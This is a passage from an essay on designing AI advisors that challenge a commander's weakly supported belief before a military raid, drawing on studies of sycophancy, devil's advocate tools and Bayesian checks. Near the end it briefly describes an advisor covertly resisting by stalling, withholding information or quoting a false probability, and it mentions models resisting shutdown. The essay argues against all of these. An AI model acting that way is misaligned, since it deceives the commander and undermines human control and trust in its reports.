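The advisor should first trace each claim to its origin. The flag, the note, the summary and the briefing all lead back to one sensor reading, so it should report one source and a 31 percent chance of explosives. Designers shouldn't rely on a language model to detect the repetition as it reads, because repeating an observation sometimes changed the models' answers in experiments by Feng and colleagues. It would be safer to give the sensor reading an identifier that stays attached to every document that relies on it. The advisor could then count sources by counting distinct identifiers.

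Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose something similar for teams of AI models. Their system would store each belief separately from the text the models produce. Whenever a belief changed, people could see the change, the evidence for it and whether the source was reliable. A filter would limit or reject changes that have little evidence behind them but exploit the recipient's vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues also want the system to check whether apparent agreement comes from independent evidence. In their example, a seller's software agents bid and comment in an online auction to create an impression of demand, and a buyer concludes that the item is valuable although nobody has provided any evidence about it. They also warn that an agent can store an early error in its memory and later retrieve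 it as apparent corroboration. The warehouse tool would do this if it saved its own summary and found it again the next day.

The practical obstacles to their proposal include false alarms and the difficulty of running it on a large scale. Another is that intelligence services often conceal their sources, as they did with Curveball. If a second report about the warehouse arrives from an unnamed source, the advisor should say that it can't tell whether the report is independent. It could still give a range of probabilities, from 31 percent if the report repeats the sensor reading to 64 percent if it is independent and as strong as the flag.

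The advisor should also compare the latest version of a claim with the original and restore whatever people have dropped, such as the word "possible" or the date of a record. In the vasculitis case, this would have told the follow-up doctors how unsure their colleagues had been. But officers reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike, so an advisor that restores every caveat may achieve little. It should restore only the caveats that could change the decision, and give the reader something to do about each one. For example, "Nobody has compared this record with last month's image" is harder for an officer to ignore than "this record may be out of date", because it names a task that takes a few minutes.

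The advisor should also keep listing the rival explanations, each with a probability. After the flag, it might give 31 percent to explosives, 60 percent to a fertiliser business and 9 percent to anything else. (The split between the last two is invented.) A list without probabilities could backfire, since the English family doctors may have been reassured by seeing their own diagnosis on such a list. Probabilities may help because the commander can see that fertiliser is about twice as likely as the explanation he favours.

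For each rival explanation, the advisor should work out what evidence it would predict and ask whether anyone has looked for it. A fertiliser business would probably have customers and might appear in a business register. "No evidence of commercial use" could mean that someone searched the register and found nothing, or that nobody searched it. Suppose the register lists 60 percent of fertiliser businesses and 5 percent of explosives stores, the latter under cover names. A search that finds nothing is then about 2.4 times as likely for an explosives store as for a fertiliser business. If nobody has searched, the register provides no evidence either way.

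Shea (2021), in *Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias*, argued that AI tools for intelligence analysts were finding more of what an analyst already expected. In Shea's example, an analyst hears that a country is using a chemical agent in a new weapon, finds a good deal of support for the idea and no sign of another use for the chemical, and reports the weapon. But the search tools had returned only documents that matched the analyst's queries. Shea suggested software that proposes search terms the analyst hasn't thought of, and separate searches for evidence against each step of the argument. Analysts often skip such work on short tasks because it is laborious, but a current language model could do much of it quickly. A service would need to test any instruction to seek contrary evidence on its own tool, because the instruction Xiao and Yu tried helped some models but not others.

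### Putting the disagreement first

An advisor can state a correction and still leave the operator feeling supported. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in health advice. They collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public. In each case, the clinician had rejected a false assumption in the question and answered a different question instead. For example, someone with a small bump under an arm might ask about the best treatments for lymphoma, a cancer nobody has diagnosed.

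The researchers put 100 of these questions to five models. They measured how often a model corrected at least one false assumption and how often it gave the requested advice anyway. GPT-5 scored the answers and agreed with physicians on 93 percent of a sample. In another test, the researchers told the models which assumptions were false.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Gave the advice anyway | Gave it even when told which assumptions were false |
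|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

GPT-5's first two figures add up to 161 percent, so at least 61 of its 100 answers did both. Physicians examined ten answers in which GPT-5 had made a correction. In three of them, the correction took up no more than 5 percent of the text, and the rest of the answer "drowned out" the warning.

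The last column suggests that failing to spot the mistake is only part of the problem. Even models that could identify exactly what was wrong often answered the question as asked. Telling a model to identify false assumptions before answering reduced this from 80 percent to 56 for Qwen, but only from 73 to 72 for GPT-5.

These models are no longer the newest, and the study didn't measure how readers react to a buried warning. Every question in the set also needed correcting, so a model that objected to everything would have got a perfect score. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether models correct people who are right.

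The danger for the briefing officer is easy to picture. The officer asks for a plan to raid "the explosives store", and the tool writes four good pages about routes and doors, with a sentence on page three about the single sensor. A better answer would open like this:

> The claim that this building holds explosives rests on one sensor reading, which the note, the summary and the briefing all repeat. Its estimated probability is 31 percent, below the commander's 80 percent threshold for a raid.

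It is harder to decide whether the tool should then write the plan. By the standard of *MedRedFlag*, writing it would mean accepting the false assumption. But planning a raid isn't the same as carrying it out, and soldiers without a plan would be in more danger if explosives did turn up. The tool could write the plan and state at the top which test result must come in before anyone uses it. A finished plan may still make the raid harder to cancel, because it adds to the work already done.

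### A check that can change the decision

An objection is more useful if the advisor also proposes a check. It should look for the one whose result would differ most between the rival explanations. Another night of drone video of men loading sacks would be a poor choice, because the sacks would look the same under either explanation. Suppose instead that dust from the loading bay can be tested for finished explosives, and that fertiliser doesn't trigger the test. If the test is right 91 percent of the time, whether or not the building holds explosives, a positive result is about 10 times as likely when the building holds them as when it doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 91 ÷ 9).

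| Check | Probability after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| More video of sacks (ratio 1) | 31% | 31% |
| Second sensor, right 80% of the time | 64% | 10% |
| Dust test, right 91% of the time | 82% | 4% |

Only the dust test can raise the commander's confidence above his 80 percent threshold. To raise it that far from 31 percent, a check that is equally accurate for warehouses with and without explosives has to be right more than 90 percent of the time. Among 100 flagged warehouses, about 31 hold explosives. The test would come back positive for 28 of those and for 6 of the 69 harmless ones, so the commander would order 34 raids and find explosives in 28.

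The advisor can also work out what the test is worth. If wrongly holding back costs 1 and a wrong raid costs 4, the expected costs are as follows:

| Choice at 31 percent | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Raid now | 2.77 |
| Hold back for good | 0.31 |
| Test, and raid only if positive | 0.28 |

Most of the gain comes from telling the commander that the right figure is 31 percent, not 97. The test adds little here because a positive result raises his estimate only just past his threshold. In the urgent version of the case, where his threshold is 25 percent, the test helps much more. Raiding at once has an expected loss of 0.69, and testing first cuts it to 0.15.

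Before anyone collects the dust, the advisor should state what each result would mean and ask the commander to agree. Otherwise he may explain away a negative result, as analysts did with the wall that blocked Curveball's trailers. The advisor should also ask whether the test could fail for the same reason as the sensor. If fertiliser dust triggers the test at half of the harmless flagged buildings, a positive result raises the probability to only 45 percent.

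### When the operator is about to act

Suppose the commander announces that he will raid at dawn without the test. He has become more certain, but the evidence has not changed. The advisor should keep its estimate at 31 percent, however often he repeats that he is sure, and ask why he is sure. If an informant has told him about crates in the building, that is new evidence and the estimate should rise.

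If the commander has nothing new, the advisor can ask for a second person, who has no earlier answer to defend. That person should receive the sensor data and the possible explanations, but not the commander's conclusion or the advisor's estimate. The organisation should choose this person beforehand, because an AI system that made the choice itself could pick someone likely to agree with it, and would take over some of the commander's authority.

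A junior analyst may share the AI advisor's doubts but be afraid to voice them. Limited evidence favours an advisor that raises its own objections over one that presents the analyst's as its own. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with 24 groups, each made up of three "seniors" and one "junior". When the AI rephrased and posted the junior's private messages, juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI raised only its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and people's satisfaction improved. The roles were assigned, so the experiment is weak evidence about real careers.

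As a last step, the advisor can decline to endorse the raid. It would state its estimate, put its reasons on record and refuse to write that the intelligence "confirms" explosives. It should not work slowly, withhold information or falsely quote 10 percent in the hope of stopping the commander. If he once caught it distorting an estimate, he would have good reason to ignore the next one. He may also know something the advisor doesn't, and covert resistance could then stop a raid that ought to happen.

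### Recommending, laying out the evidence or arguing back

Designers can build these behaviours into different kinds of tools. Most AI advisors recommend an answer. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, which makes no recommendation but helps people weigh the evidence for and against their own hypotheses. An AI can also act as a devil's advocate and argue against whatever a person or group believes.

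*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI advisor. Each of 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, first alone and then with help from an AI. The recommender named a category. The "analyzer" showed words that counted for and against every category, and marked two categories as likely. The devil's advocate showed only evidence against the person's choice, even when the AI agreed with it. People working alone were about 80 percent accurate, and the AI was right either 90 or 65 percent of the time.

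Among people using the better AI, those who received recommendations were the most accurate. Among those using the worse one, people with the analyzer did best, although their lead over people with the recommender could have been due to chance. The devil's advocate made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also less likely to benefit when it was right, and participants were reluctant to use it again. This is a small study of an easy task, but its main lesson, that a tool should recommend only when it is more accurate than its user, is still plausible. A service facing a new threat in an unfamiliar town may not know whether its tool meets that condition.

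Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people demand before they say yes. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present, with misleading words mixed in. Some people had no help. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, on their own or with additional material, and one group could explore the evidence without any recommendation. The researchers calculated two quantities from each person's answers:

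sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well someone can tell a real theme from a false one, and the criterion measures how reluctant they are to say a theme is present.

Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, but recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34. Suppose an analyst approves sending soldiers into 60 percent of real explosives stores and 10 percent of harmless buildings. If the criterion fell by 0.34 and the analyst's sensitivity stayed the same, those figures would rise to 72 and 17 percent.

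People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion only 0.09 below that of people without help, and this difference could be due to chance. Benk and Miller conclude that this design leaves people's standards of evidence intact. Their results support that only weakly, because the gap between this group and people given a plain recommendation was 0.10, which is small given the uncertainty in each figure. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation.

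The lower criterion that Benk and Miller call a "bias" may partly have corrected excessive caution, because participants without help were strongly inclined to say no. But more false alarms are a serious problem for a commander whose threshold is 80 percent.

Other designs mix these approaches. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes one called Deliberative AI, in which the person and the AI each state a view and then discuss where they differ. This design would still give the briefing officer something close to a recommendation, because anyone who knows that the threshold is 80 percent can see what the advisor's estimate of 31 percent implies. But if the advisor hid its estimate, the officer would have to combine the evidence alone, and people who do that often count the same source twice.

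### Devil's advocates in groups

Commanders usually decide with staff around them, so experiments on groups are closer to the real setting. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Every group saw a prediction from an AI that was right in only about 56 percent of the cases. Some groups had a language model act as devil's advocate, challenging either the group's majority or the AI's prediction. It either asked three questions at the start or joined the discussion throughout.

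Only the version that joined in and challenged the AI's prediction made groups detectably more accurate. The gain was small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, the chance of at least one reaching significance by luck would be almost one in five if the tests were independent. The improvement also came mainly on the kinds of cases the AI had been trained on, but a dissenter is most needed on unfamiliar ones. Challenging the group's own majority, which is closest to what a red team does, had no detectable effect on accuracy. The most accurate groups also rated their own performance and teamwork the lowest, so a service that judged such a tool by user satisfaction might drop the version that worked.

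*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Each of 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates. Every member knew some facts that the others did not, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In some groups a language model followed the discussion and chose when to step in. It could summarise, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when people agreed too quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings or the correct answer. All three members chose the right candidate in 33 percent of the groups without the model and 57 percent of the groups with it.

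The experiment can't show how much of the gain was due to the devil's advocate, because the same model also summarised and prompted. Members began with information that favoured different candidates, so no shared mistake was pushing them towards agreement, as one would in a confirmation cascade. Success also required a unanimous vote, which groups with the model were much more likely to reach, so part of the gain may have come from helping people to agree. That kind of help could do harm if the commander's staff all believe the same wrong report. Still, an AI can help a group without knowing the answer, for example by asking whether anyone in the room has been inside the warehouse.

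### Reasons to doubt a dissenting advisor

People may stop listening to an advisor that objects all the time. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) proposes a hypothetical model in which moderate dissent improves decisions and makes people want more of it, while too much tires them and makes the discussion unpleasant until they stop using the tool. One participant in the accompanying study said that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to decide without the AI and save the energy. Another, who had been in the minority, was glad not to be the only person with a different opinion.

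Objecting selectively would help. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposed raids rest on weak evidence. If the advisor objects to 27 of those and 7 of the other 70, an objection raises the chance that a proposal is weak from 30 percent to 79 percent. A service could measure this by recording the advisor's objections and what people later found. Ma's devil's advocate argued against every choice, so it could not have built up a record of objecting more often to weak ones.

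Delay can also kill, and an advisor that always asks for another check will sometimes be responsible for deaths. It should say how long a check would take and weigh the check against the risk of waiting. In the urgent version of the warehouse case, waiting for the dust test is the better choice unless there is more than about a 65 percent chance that the bomb-makers, if they exist, will strike before the result arrives. Above that threshold, the advisor should tell the commander that, given how bad he considers each mistake, a raid is justified at 31 percent, even on a single weak source.

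The advisor may be wrong. Its 31 percent assumes that one in ten warehouses of this kind holds explosives. If three in ten do, the flag alone raises the probability to 63 percent. The advisor should therefore show the figures behind its estimate, so that an officer who knows the town can correct them. It also often reads the same files as the operator, so its agreement adds little. Its objections suffer less from this problem if they point to something anyone can verify, such as a missing date or an unsearched register, because the commander can send someone to check without having to trust the advisor.

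Finally, the commander may reply that the decision is his, because he answers for the raid and has to judge how bad each mistake would be. None of the behaviours described here takes the decision away from him. But an advisor that pressed hard enough might do so in practice, especially if officers feared that an inquiry would use its objection against them. They might then avoid raids that the evidence supported so as not to overrule the advisor.

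### What developers ask of their models

The companies that build these models publish rules for their behavior. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be honest about their uncertainty and to give their real opinion, even when it is unwelcome. Claude should point out a course of action that seems mistaken, then respect the decision of the person it works for. It may openly refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not deceive, sabotage, or resist people who are entitled to stop it. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, warns against sycophancy and asks models to express uncertainty that matters to the user. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should briefly say so and accept the user's choice. It must not try to avoid being shut down.

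Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026 and has opened it to public consultation. The 37-page draft should guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) relates the draft to growing industry concern about control of future systems. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

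These principles support most of the behaviours described here. An advisor that reports 31 percent, objects openly and then lets the commander decide would satisfy all three companies. The principles also rule out the worst forms of resistance, such as secretly sabotaging the raid plan.

They give less guidance on how hard an advisor should press an objection. One brief remark may be enough when someone is about to buy the wrong laptop, but it seems too little before a raid in which people could die. A principle of human control doesn't settle this either, since the commander stays in control whether the advisor objects once or five times. It is also unclear whether the same rules apply to military tools, because Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

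Respecting the user's decision is also ambiguous when someone else makes the decision. The briefing officer, who is the advisor's user, may read its objection, disagree and leave it out of the briefing. The advisor would have been honest with the officer, but the commander would still hear only that the building is full of explosives. For the commander to hear the 31 percent figure, it has to be in the first line of the officer's summary, and the officer has to read it aloud.
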